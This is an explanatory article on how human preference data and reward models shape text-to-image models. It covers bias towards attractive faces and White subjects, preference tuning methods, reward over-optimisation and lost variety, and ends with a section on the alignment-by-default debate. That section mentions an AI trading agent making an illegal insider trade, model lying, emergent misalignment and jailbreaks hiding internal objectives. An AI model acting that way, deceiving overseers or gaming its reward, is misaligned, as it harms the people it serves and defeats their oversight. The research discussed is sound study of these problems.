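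A similar bias appears in reward models trained on human choices. Mannering and colleagues used an image editor to change 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 portraits. They made four versions for each attribute, or 16,000 images in all, and measured how strongly the size of each edit correlated with the reward. "Attractive" had the strongest correlation for four of the five preference models:

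| Preference model | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

The researchers suggest that ImageReward was less affected because its annotators' instructions emphasised fidelity over personal taste. CLIP didn't show the same pattern, although PickScore and HPS v2.1 both started from it. This suggests that those two models learned to favour attractive faces from records of human choices rather than from captions.

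Editing a face can also introduce flaws that could affect the scores, so the team tested HPSv3 on two collections of real, unedited portraits. The bias was weaker on these but still present, with a correlation of 0.35 between HPSv3's scores and people's attractiveness labels in both collections.

A developer could therefore rise on a leaderboard by making faces prettier, even if nothing else improved. Many voters would choose those images, but they wouldn't be more realistic or help a user who had asked for an ordinary-looking person. People can choose differently when judging realism. Yang and colleagues found that voters asked about fidelity still favoured real photographs over images from the most popular generator.

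### Shared and private taste

Psychologists distinguish shared taste, which makes most people prefer one picture to another, from private taste, which is specific to a person. We can write person $u$'s rating of picture $i$ as

$$r_{ui}=m_i+t_{ui}+e_{ui}$$

where $m_i$ is the picture's general appeal, $t_{ui}$ is that person's private taste, and $e_{ui}$ is chance variation, such as a slip of the hand. Averaging over many people leaves mostly $m_i$, the quantity that an ordinary reward model tries to predict. If each person rates a picture only once, private taste and chance variation look the same, so disagreement alone doesn't show how much private taste there is.

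In the earlier study of women's faces by Zhan and colleagues, individual taste explained about as much of the men's ratings as culture did, which suggests that taste varies a lot from person to person. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images. Fifteen people rated each image, shown on its own, using a slider from "bad" to "excellent". The images came from two recent generators, FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, and covered subjects where tastes are likely to differ, such as art, fashion and cinematic photography.

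The team trained a predictor that uses a person's past ratings and details such as age and gender. They tested it on people outside the training data, after giving it 15 of each person's ratings. It chose the picture the person had rated higher 66.3% of the time, while HPSv3, which gives everyone the same answer, did so 64.3% of the time. Most of what either model could predict was therefore shared taste, or at least not specific to the rater.

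Pairs that people disagree on are a harder test, because a model that gives everyone the same answer can do no better than chance. The personal predictor was right on 61.4% of these pairs for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people. It would have scored 50% if the disagreements were random, so personal taste is partly predictable. Many errors involved pictures that a person had rated almost equally. Excluding these near-ties raised the overall accuracy to nearly 80%.

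A user study by Maerten and colleagues gives a better idea of how much personalisation matters. They had a language model rewrite prompts repeatedly, keeping the versions whose images scored highest on a predictor of one person's preferences. Participants then made 7,650 comparisons, from which the team calculated Elo scores. The original images scored 1,016, images optimised for other people 1,038, and images optimised for the voter 1,065.

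Of the 49-point gain, 22 points came from changes that people liked even in images optimised for someone else, and 27 came from tailoring images to the individual. Tailoring therefore mattered about as much as general improvement, but a 27-point lead means a win rate of only about 54%. The study covered 18 prompts and personalised images for six people, so these proportions could be quite different for a larger group.

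Older datasets may also support research on personal taste. For example, Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses choices from its 631 most active users to train and test personal reward models. A conventional reward model trained on the same choices would treat differences between these users as noise.

### Whose preferences count

An average also depends on who took part. Almost 89% of the annotators for HPD v3 were aged 18 to 40. When Maerten and colleagues used their predictor to optimise images for different age groups, the versions for younger people were more saturated. This difference was predicted rather than measured by direct vote, but it suggests that a reward model could reflect one group's liking for vivid colour rather than a universal preference.

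The race and gender of the people in a picture can also affect its score. *Bias at the End of the Score* compares reward scores for images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt included a negative word such as "dishonest". Scores for images of men and women at work also tended to follow the share of women in each occupation in the United States, with higher scores for images that fitted existing employment patterns.

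These biases can change who appears in a picture. In another experiment, the researchers kept the generator fixed and adjusted its starting noise to raise the reward. They began with noise that produced people of different races, and used prompts such as "a photo of a doctor" that didn't mention race. Optimising for HPS turned 89.2% of the images of non-White people into images that appeared to show White people, and optimising for ImageReward did so for 76.1%. With PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

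Some of this bias may come from the networks on which reward models are built, or from the images that raters saw, rather than from human votes. The same optimisation with CLIP, which learned from captions instead of preferences, turned 36.2% of the non-White subjects White. The researchers also used CLIP's features to classify race, so classification errors could affect the exact percentages. Still, developers who tune a generator on these scores may change the race or gender of the people it shows without any user asking for that.

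### What a quick vote leaves out

A vote usually records a first impression. In two examples that Ma and colleagues give from HPD v3, annotators took averages of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds to choose between two images, and the fastest answered in about one second. Annotators can notice colour, composition or an attractive face in that time, but a missing object or a sixth finger is easier to overlook. Ban and colleagues say that reward models trained on votes mostly fail to detect whether an image includes every requested object, and they added a separate checklist to test for this.

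More time might change some choices. In the study of faces, participants who took longer tended to show less bias towards attractive ones, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant. Randomly assigning people to decide quickly or slowly would test this better.

Votes are also comparative. Adding 100 to every score in the Bradley–Terry model leaves all the predicted win rates unchanged, so the scores don't show whether people like both images in a pair or dislike both. Maerten and colleagues' slider gives some information about this, since a person can rate every picture as poor.

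Long-term liking is harder still to measure. Someone choosing a picture for their wall might want it to stay interesting for years, but a vote records what appeals to them immediately. Brielmann and Dayan theorize that people value pictures partly for what they can learn from them. This gives a reason to expect the two judgments to differ, because people may have little left to learn from a striking image after several viewings. Researchers could test this by letting people live with the images for a few weeks and then asking them to choose again.

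## What preference tuning adds to a base model, and what it damages

Tuning an image model on people's votes can improve it, even though the votes record quick first impressions. In every human comparison below, people preferred the tuned model's images to those of the model it started from. For recent models, the margin is usually no more than about three votes to two. Tuning too hard on such votes makes images worse, and even successful tuning tends to make them more alike.

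### How developers tune a model

The simplest method is to fine-tune on images that curators selected. This is still likelihood training, because the loss makes each selected image more probable and has no term for the rejected ones.

*Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Diffusion-DPO, which also learns from the rejected images. It is the diffusion version of the DPO method that Esser and colleagues used on Stable Diffusion 3. Rearranging the formula for the preference-weighted distribution shows that an image's reward equals $\beta\log\big(q^*(x)/p(x)\big)$ plus a constant, which cancels when we compare two images for the same prompt. The tuned model's probabilities can therefore replace a separate reward model, and training fits them to the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula.

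Diffusion models can't compute exact probabilities, so the method uses their errors in estimating noise instead. Let $E^w$ be the squared error on the image people preferred and $E^l$ the squared error on the one they rejected. The objective, in the form that *When Preference Labels Fall Short* uses but with shorter notation, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\big[(E^w_\theta-E^w_{\text{ref}})-(E^l_\theta-E^l_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

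Here $\theta$ marks the model in training, "ref" marks a frozen copy of the starting model, $T$ is the number of noise levels, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the starting model has an error of 0.20 on both images. Before tuning, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If tuning lowers the error on the preferred image to 0.19 and raises it on the rejected image to 0.22, the bracket becomes −0.03. With $\beta T=100$, the loss falls to 0.05.

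Errors of 0.21 and 0.24 would give the same loss, although the model would then be worse at both images. The loss depends only on the difference between the two errors, so training can lower it by increasing both, as long as the error on the rejected image grows faster. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* reports that sample quality degraded after several steps with a related objective, and the researchers had to cap the term for the negative example.

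Reinforcement learning uses images that the model produces during training rather than a fixed set of pairs. In Flow-GRPO, a widely used version, the model draws a group of images for one prompt and a reward model scores them. Each image's advantage is its score relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average score and $s$ is its standard deviation. If four images score 6, 7, 7 and 8, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the denoising steps that led to the best image more likely and those that led to the worst less likely. The sampler adds some random noise at each step, so that the group contains different routes to compare. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

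*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler signal. The method makes two similar images from the same starting noise and pushes the model in the direction from the lower-scoring image to the higher-scoring one. It learns quickly enough to use a person's judgments instead of a reward model. One of the researchers judged 3,200 pairs in about four hours, while the model trained on the answers over 50 rounds. The published examples improve visibly, but no independent raters compared them.

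### Before and after, judged by people

The largest gain came from the simplest method, fine-tuning on a small set of hand-picked images. *Emu* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta model that was pre-trained on 1.1 billion captioned images and then fine-tuned on only a few thousand that people had carefully selected. The fine-tuned model beat the pre-trained one 82.9% of the time. The process used no preference pairs or reward model, so the whole gain counts as likelihood alone in the loose sense, but not in the strict sense, because the fine-tuning was meant to teach the model the curators' taste.

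Wallace and colleagues used DPO to tune Stable Diffusion XL on about 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic. On PartiPrompts, people preferred the tuned model to the original system 69% of the time, even though the original also used a refinement model. Stable Diffusion XL's published recipe includes no earlier preference tuning, so this comparison isolates the effect of the pairs fairly well. DPO also improved a newer model, Stable Diffusion 3, in the votes at both 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

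Public leaderboards allow similar comparisons for three models from 2025 and 2026. The last column converts each gap with the Elo formula.

| Starting model | Elo before | Elo after | Gap | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 1,115 | 1,193 | 78 | 61% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 1,132.8 | 1,202.1 | 69 | 60% |
| Ideogram-4 | 1,204 | 1,223.5 | 20 | 53% |

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report the Qwen results in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model to generate images and another to edit them, then taught a single model to imitate both. Its rating rose in every category, with the largest gains in 3D modelling (93 points) and photorealism (91 points).

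Xu and colleagues also report that the model's overall score on Qwen-Image-Bench rose from 55.23 to 57.84. The score comes from an automatic judge trained on more than 130,000 image–prompt pairs labelled by 80 professional artists. Creative generation improved by 6.72 points and real-world fidelity by 4.29, but aesthetics improved by only 1.57 and prompt match by 1.64. These two small gains are surprising, because two of the three reward models for image generation targeted aesthetics and prompt match directly. The gains in realism fit the votes, but we can't convert the overall gain of 2.61 points into a share of people who would prefer the new images.

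The results for the other two models come from Ban and colleagues, who trained them on a mixture of rewards described below. The gain for Ideogram-4 is small but probably real. Its rating has a margin of error of 4 points before tuning and 13 after. If these are independent 95% margins, the true gain is between about 6 and 33 points. That corresponds to a win rate of 51% to 55% over the untuned model, so someone comparing a single pair of images would hardly notice the improvement.

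### Do stronger models gain less?

Ideogram-4 had the highest starting rating in the table and gained the least. FLUX.2-dev had two further stages of work that Ideogram-4 didn't, so their total gains aren't quite comparable. But after the first stage, which both models had, FLUX.2-dev had already gained 57.5 points, about three times Ideogram-4's gain, and reached 1,190.3.

Other evidence is less consistent. Ban and colleagues also asked two language models that can process images to compare outputs from before and after this first stage. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash preferred the tuned images 64.2% of the time for FLUX.2-dev and 55.3% for Ideogram-4. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also preferred the tuned images, but more often for Ideogram-4 (62.3%) than for FLUX.2-dev (56.1%). The Qwen ratings may also come from a different leaderboard, which would make its starting point incomparable with the others.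 Three models are too few to establish that gains diminish, though that would be unsurprising.

Human judgment had already shaped these "base" models. The Qwen model had apparently been fine-tuned, and FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4 are finished products whose makers may well have tuned them on preferences before release. The leaderboard gaps therefore show what another round of tuning adds. They probably understate the total contribution of human judgment, and a small gap doesn't show that likelihood training alone nearly matches human preference.

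### Does tuning add ability or select from it?

Preference tuning might give a model a new ability, or it might only make the model do more often what the base model already does sometimes. Researchers can distinguish the two by drawing several images from the base model and keeping the best one, a method called best-of-N. If the best of a few base images is as good as one tuned image, the base model already had the ability.

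*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a copy tuned with Flow-GRPO. The reward came from an automatic detector that checked whether each image contained the right objects in the right colours, numbers and positions, so it measured correctness rather than taste. The test used 398 new prompts, and an image counted as correct only if two automatic judges both passed it.

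By that standard, a single image from the base model was correct for 41.2% of the prompts, and a single image from the tuned model for 68.0%. With a perfect picker, which finds a correct image whenever one exists, the base model needed about 7.5 images to match one tuned image. A practical picker, a vision-language model that answered one yes-or-no question about each image, chose a correct image from 16 base images for only 58.8% of the prompts, although the 16 included a correct image for 75.6%.

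People then judged the selected images. The table shows the chosen base image's lead over one tuned image, in percentage points, so a negative number means the tuned model did better.

| Who chose the base image | Base images | All prompts | No position requested | Position requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, first check | 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Vision-language model, second check | 16 | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
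| Larger vision-language model | 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| A person | 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

For the four fifths of prompts that didn't mention a position, selecting from the base model's images was enough to match the tuned model. A person found a correct image among the first three base images about as often as a single tuned image was correct. For prompts that did mention a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person found a correct image among eight base images for only 52% of the prompts, while one tuned image was correct for 92%. The last row may overstate the base model's accuracy somewhat, because one person judged its images for each prompt in sequence, but the same pattern appears with every picker.

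More tries per prompt narrowed the difference between the tuned and base models but didn't remove it. With up to 128 tries per prompt, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model didn't, and the base model solved 3 that the tuned model didn't. After 1,024 tries, the base model had solved half of those 20. Most of the remaining prompts specified both a position and unusual colours, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. The base model may still be able to draw these, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row, though successes that rare are of little practical use.

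The tuned model's results also differ from the preference-weighted distribution. If the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, that distribution multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$ for every prompt. Bhatnagar found that the odds rose about sixfold on average. Applied uniformly, this would turn a 50% success rate into 86%, but a 1% rate into only 6%. The actual gains varied much more between prompts and were larger where the base model was weaker. With a uniform increase, the tuned model would have been right 61.5% of the time, but it was right 68.0% of the time. This suggests that the model learned something about arranging objects that carried over between prompts, as well as favouring images it could already draw.

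Most of the improvement from preference tuning comes early in sampling, when the model sets the layout. On 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar let the tuned model take the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model take the rest. This kept 89% of the improvement, while reversing the order kept only 30%.

Taste could behave differently, because there is no single correct answer to find. Suppose that everyone ranked the images for a prompt in the same order and that a picker knew this order. The best of $N$ base images would then lose to one new base image only if the new one were the best of all $N+1$, so its win rate would be

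$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

If viewers all agreed and the picker made no mistakes, the better of two base images would beat another base image 67% of the time, and the best of five would beat it 83% of the time. The tuned Qwen model's 61% win rate is below the first figure, and Emu's 82.9% is about equal to the second. Real viewers disagree and real pickers make mistakes, so matching these win rates would take more images in practice. Still, the calculation makes it plausible that much of the gain in taste comes from selection. This would be easy to check by having people vote between one tuned image and the best of several base images.

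Even if tuning mostly selects among images the base model can already produce, it is useful because it saves computation. On the hardware that Bhatnagar used, best-of-16 took about 16 times as much computation as a single image. Replacing it with a single image from a tuned model would make up for 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

### Tuning without preference labels

Developers can get some of the same benefit without asking people to compare images. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* starts from professional photographs in HPD v3. Software finds the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and an older Stable Diffusion model redraws it, usually badly. The original serves as the preferred image and the damaged copy as the rejected one.

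The researchers kept 512 of these pairs. They first trained each model to favour real photographs over its own output, then applied Diffusion-DPO to the pairs. They compared the results with models tuned on 851,000 human-labelled pairs, using the reward model HPSv3:

| Model | Before tuning | 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 512 constructed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.98 | 6.80 | 7.33 |
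| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 10.03 | 10.79 | 12.77 |

These scores favour the new method somewhat, because HPSv3 had learned from professional photographs of this kind. The new method also did better in a small study with 18 people. The newly tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 model beat the original on 11 of 15 prompts (73%) in each of two categories, anime and concept art. But the researchers counted a prompt as a win if most participants preferred the tuned image, which makes the advantage look larger than a share of votes would. For example, if all 18 people judged every prompt and each independently chose the tuned image 60% of the time, the tuned model would win 74% of prompts.

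Nobody labelled the pairs, but human preference still influenced which images were used. An aesthetic model had helped to choose the photographs for HPD v3, and the researchers selected the final 512 with PickScore, which was trained on users' votes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still reached 6.91 on HPSv3 when they skipped their own selection steps, and it reached 8.67 when they replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai. The Civitai version used more human preference, because an image's popularity reflects what people like.

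*Free Lunch Alignment* changes the captions instead of the images. A language model rewrites the caption of a good image so that it no longer fits, for example by replacing "inside" with "outside", and training teaches the generator to prefer the original caption. The researchers started with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and first fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on a collection of about a million high-quality synthetic images. They then measured how often the new model scored higher than the original on prompts from HPD v2:

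| Training | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 76.3% | 75.8% | 76.0% | 52.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then caption comparisons | 83.3% | 79.0% | 82.3% | 56.0% |

On the three preference scores, at least 79% of the gain over 50% came from ordinary fine-tuning. The caption comparisons mattered more for the CLIP score. No people judged these images, so the proportions could differ in a real vote. The results still agree with Emu's in that a model can gain a great deal from likelihood training on better pictures before a preference objective is added. Most of the gain is then due to how people or software selected the pictures.

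### When the reward rises and the pictures get worse

A reward model only estimates what people like. It learns from images made by existing generators, while tuning pushes the image model towards images that score unusually well. Some of these are images that people prefer, and others are images that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation begins when scores keep rising but people no longer like the images more.

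When Ban and colleagues tuned FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising, while quality soon levelled off and then fell. This happened with both PickScore and their own reward model, which was trained on Arena votes. They measured quality by having Gemini compare the tuned model's images with the original's on 1,000 prompts. The best win rate was 50.7% with the Arena reward and 46.1% with PickScore. Ideogram-4 did worse, with best win rates of 26.6% and 33.4%.

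After tuning on the Arena reward, images looked as good as before or better, but they left out more of what the prompts asked for. This can happen because the reward combines several qualities into a single score. If making a picture more attractive raises the score more than including an object the prompt asked for, training will favour the more attractive picture.

Ban and colleagues added a checklist to catch such omissions, but it led to cluttered pictures, because adding extra objects can make every item easier to recognise. They then penalised unrequested additions, but only for prompts that a language model had classified as strict. A request for "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for a background, while a request for a spaceship with no background doesn't.

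They also looked through 205 failures of the resulting model and found two common faults. Some images contained unrequested, garbled writing, and others looked like photographs when the prompt had requested a different style. For example, a prompt that named the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow produced something close to a photograph. The team built detectors for both faults, and if a detector found one, an above-average preference score counted only as average. They then averaged the weights of the models trained with and without this cap.

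| Rewards used to tune FLUX.2-dev | Win rate, Arena reward model | Win rate, PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| With a penalty for unrequested additions | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| With vetoes as well | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 62.6% |

These win rates come from Gemini, and the team reported the best of five checkpoints from each training run on the same prompts, so they may be slightly too high. In votes from real people, the model with the penalty had an expected win rate of 58% over the original, and the averaged model had 60%. A checklist without any preference reward did badly, at 36.6%, so people's choices contained information that the checklist missed.

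How the detectors were used in the reward mattered as much as having them. When the team gave extra reward for avoiding the faults instead of using vetoes, the win rate with the Arena reward model fell from 63.5% to 52.6%. A veto stops the model from gaining reward through a fault, without adding another score it can exploit.

Training the reward model on more votes also helped. With the same recipe, the win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, and 64.2% with the full set. A reward model with fewer errors should be harder to exploit, but the last fifty-fold increase in votes raised the win rate by only 3.5 points.

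Xu and colleagues tried to slow over-optimisation by training on only some of the 40 denoising steps, favouring the noisiest ones, which determine the overall layout. Training on all 40 damaged the images within a few rounds. They also trained their reward models on scores from 1 to 5 for individual images instead of choices between two. In their examples, this produced finer textures and fewer flaws, perhaps because scores can show that both images in a pair are poor.

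Some damage comes from the training method rather than from the reward. McAllister and colleagues saw grid-like patterns that came and went after long training with Flow-GRPO. They attribute these to random changes that neither raise the reward nor lower it much, and that accumulate over many updates. Their method makes fewer such changes. It reached the same reward up to 19 times faster than Flow-GRPO and showed no grids after equally long training.

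### Less variety

Tuning is meant to shift a model towards certain images, so some loss of variety is intended. Bhatnagar estimates that 32 images from the base model contained the equivalent of 4.3 clearly different ones, compared with 3.1 for the tuned model. That model was rewarded for correctness, not style, and rewards for taste may reduce variety faster. McAllister and colleagues found that every reward they tried reduced variety, with PickScore doing so fastest and a reward for matching the prompt slowest. At the same level of reward, their more efficient method lost about as much variety as Flow-GRPO.

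Guidance also reduces variety, so the right comparison depends on whether people use the base model with guidance. McAllister and colleagues' tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, sampled without guidance, had about as much variety as the guided base model and showed more detail. Guidance alone would therefore have removed some of the variety that tuning may seem to remove.

When Xu and colleagues left guidance out of both image generation and training, the reward rose steadily, but the model gradually lost the ability to imitate particular styles or draw well-known people. Using guidance for both made training unstable and eventually ruined the images. They settled on using guidance only to generate the images that the reward models scored.

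Side-by-side votes don't reveal a lack of variety, so a developer who wants to preserve variety has to measure it separately or limit how far tuning can move the model. Mixing in other data may also help. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* applied its photograph-based pairs to a model already tuned with Flow-GRPO, and the example images had less uniform styles. By contrast, Diffusion-DPO on human-labelled pairs raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's preference scores but lowered its image-quality score from 4.09 to 3.96.

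### The "AI look" and requests for ugliness

Users often recognise the result of this narrowing. When Krea released FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs in 2025, it described the "AI look" as blurred backgrounds, waxy skin and dull composition, and argued that aesthetic scores and averaged preferences push models towards this style. Krea started from a rawer version of FLUX and tuned it towards its own taste, because it believed that a model meant to please everyone on average may fully satisfy no one. This is still preference tuning, but Krea chose more narrowly and explicitly whose preferences to follow.

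The problem is most obvious when someone wants an unattractive picture. An artist may need a badly lit room, a clumsy drawing or a disturbing face. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested such requests in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* and found that models tuned for aesthetics often produced conventionally beautiful images anyway. Reward models also gave low scores to deliberately ugly images that matched their prompts, so further training on those scores would make the problem worse.

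Most people might still vote for the beautiful image if they saw both without knowing why someone had asked for the ugly one. Aesthetic preference and prompt adherence differ most clearly in this case, and collecting more general votes wouldn't necessarily help. Ban and colleagues solve part of the problem with checks for requested styles, which stop the model from gaining reward when it turns an illustration into a photograph. A similar check could cover requests for ugly images, but someone would first have to recognise the failure and write the check.

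Another remedy is to release a version of the model saved before this tuning. Krea did so with Krea 2 Raw, which other developers can tune towards a different taste. They need this version because tuning with a new reward can't easily bring back kinds of picture that earlier tuning has almost eliminated. But Krea 2 Raw isn't meant for direct use, so most users will still see images tuned to the taste of Krea or another developer.

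## What image models show about alignment by default

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people want, including in situations their developers never tested. Much of the field's work rests on the assumption that this takes dedicated effort. Alignment by default is the claim that it may take little or none, because a system trained to predict what people write, photograph and do has to learn a lot about what they care about.

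Image models are a useful test case because developers train them on human data first and on human preferences afterwards, and people have compared the results. But "matching human values" could mean any of these:

- The network learns the concept, so its internal features contain information about what people value.
- Its samples resemble human data.
- Its outputs follow what people want.
- Its outputs stay good even when someone searches hard for the ones with the highest score.

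A network can learn what people find beautiful and still produce mostly dull pictures, because dull pictures are common in its training data. It can also produce lovely pictures in ordinary use but terrible ones when a search optimizes for extreme scores.

### Wentworth's argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out a detailed version of the claim in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He starts by imagining a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything those people do, so it must contain their values somewhere. But none of its variables is labelled "values", and nobody could tell another system to pursue those values without first working out how to find them among the molecules. Wentworth calls this correspondence between values and molecules the embedding, and concludes that predictive power alone isn't enough to identify human values.

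The same is true of trees, yet many neural networks have a single neuron, or a simple combination of a few, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest. The exact position of a molecule in a tree makes no predictable difference a mile away. A network can't represent every molecule, so training favours such summaries.

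Wentworth thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that it includes information about people's values, much as "tree" includes information about branching patterns. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

Something must still direct the system toward those values. Developers might train it on human ratings, but ratings are only a proxy, since raters make mistakes and can judge only what they see. A capable learner could get the best score by predicting the raters' judgments, including their mistakes. Wentworth hopes the ratings are too noisy for the system to learn how those judgments differ from the values themselves. If the system starts from a network that already contains a simple model of the values, using that model may be the easiest way to score well.

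This requires ratings that are good enough to identify the values but too poor to show how the raters go wrong. Suppose a model of the raters takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the existing concept of values, but predicts each rating better by 0.01 bits. With 10,000 ratings, it saves only 100 bits, so the concept of values is the simpler explanation, but with a million ratings it saves 10,000 bits and has the shorter description overall. These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't compare description lengths this explicitly, but the example shows how more data of the same kind could make the problem worse.

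Wentworth says the right range of data quality may not exist. He gives this step a 10% to 20% chance of success if the simple embedding exists, and the whole path about a 10% chance. He worries most that developers will keep whichever systems appear to work, and so select for appearances. He thinks success would be close to the best case, because the system would pursue a basically correct model of human values and could help design its successor without making small errors worse each time.

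Image researchers have tested small versions of both steps. The attractiveness read-outs from López and Triesch's face models support the idea that models learn something about taste through prediction, but the read-outs did not account for most of the variation in ratings. People's tastes also differ, so there may be no single concept of a good picture for a network to learn.

Training a model to favor good pictures has often taken little data. Emu needed only a few thousand selected images, which makes sense if the model had already learned most of what distinguishes them during pre-training. Ban and colleagues got better results as they trained their reward model on more votes, up to about 5 million, so they saw no sign of the problem in the invented example. However, they judged the results with another AI model, which may share some of the voters' mistakes.

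The bias towards attractive faces, which appeared even when people were judging image fidelity, is closer to what Wentworth feared. A model that predicts people well could learn what they value, what they say they value and what wins a hurried vote, since all three help to predict behaviour. The last of these fits the voting data best. So even if a model learns a simple concept of human values, Wentworth's plan still requires training to select it over similar concepts that fit the data better.

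### Does tuning only select what prediction has taught?

Recent defences of alignment by default rely mostly on language models. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn what is good and bad in pre-training, and that later training quickly pushes them towards the good. He discusses an Apollo Research experiment in which a trading agent built on ChatGPT made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its managers for results. Instructions that strongly discouraged such behaviour reduced its rate to nearly 0%, and instructions that strongly encouraged it raised the rate to nearly 100%. Garriga-Alonso also cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who used lie detectors inside a model to guide its training and reduced lying from 25% to 5%.

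Both results depend on an instruction or further training added after pre-training. They are evidence that steering a model towards good behaviour can be easy, but not that it is unnecessary.

The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) makes this weaker claim explicitly. Human writing is full of promises, excuses, accusations and thanks, so a model can't predict it well without learning how people judge one another. The essay calls the result a "normative prior" and argues that later training selects from it rather than building values from nothing. It also names findings that would count against this view, such as developers being able to align a system trained on no human material as easily as a language model.

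The essay cites a March 2026 comparison of base and tuned language models as predictors of human choices in strategic games. The base models did better by nearly ten to one in games with repeated rounds, where people retaliate and return favours, but the tuned models did better in single-round games. The essay suggests that pre-training preserves a wide range of human behaviour and tuning narrows it.

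Image models fit this description fairly well, since picking from several of the base model's images was usually enough to match Bhatnagar's tuned model. The exception was prompts that mentioned a position, where selection alone is less likely to explain the tuned model's results.

The Cosmos Institute essay concedes that a system can simulate human norms without being bound by them, just as an actor who plays saints convincingly may play villains equally well. Knowing that a base model can produce good behaviour is therefore not enough to predict how often it will, or for whom.

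A small amount of further training data may bring out harmful tendencies in what a model has learned, as well as good ones. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes emergent misalignment, in which further training on a seemingly harmless task gives an aligned language model broadly harmful tendencies. Critics also cite jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safety training. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026) treats them as a sign that good behaviour in training can hide a different internal objective.

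In the debate *Will We Get Alignment by Default with Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, Garriga-Alonso expects each generation of models to help align the next. His opponent, Simon, replies that we may get only one attempt and that current methods are too weak to scale.

The votes on Stable Diffusion 3 show that a larger base model doesn't remove the need for tuning. Language models provided a more striking example in 2022, when OpenAI's raters preferred answers from InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on human feedback, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The image model results don't show how many attempts we will get at alignment.

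### Noses and the most facelike image

People have also cited image generators in a dispute about how accurately a system must learn human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2009 that value is "fragile". For example, a powerful system that pursued everything people care about except variety might replay one perfect moment for ever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet face generators hardly ever leave out the nose. Grace showed eight unselected examples from a website of generated faces and recalled only one blatant failure, a face made of neon green goo. Someone working from memory might leave out the nose when drawing a face, as a child might, or boredom when listing human values. A system that learns from many examples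 makes smaller errors, and Grace doubts that small errors in values would be catastrophic, since people's values also differ and we don't usually regard that as a disaster.

The website used StyleGAN, which doesn't learn by likelihood training, but this hardly affects the argument, because Stein and colleagues found that people judged faces from diffusion models and GANs equally realistic. The website is good evidence that samples can resemble human data without missing an essential part. But sampling is only one way to use what a network has learned.

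Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, said he would take notice when the "maximally-facelike image" looked human. He meant that a system might recognise ordinary faces well and still be badly wrong about which possible image is most facelike. The discussion that followed was mainly about what such an image would be and whether any system would ever search for it.

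Some of Grace's defenders answered that image generators sample rather than maximise a score. A diffusion model samples images roughly in proportion to how common they are, and more computation or training makes them more realistic, not more extreme. This is true of ordinary sampling, but guidance and preference tuning both move the model somewhat towards higher scores.

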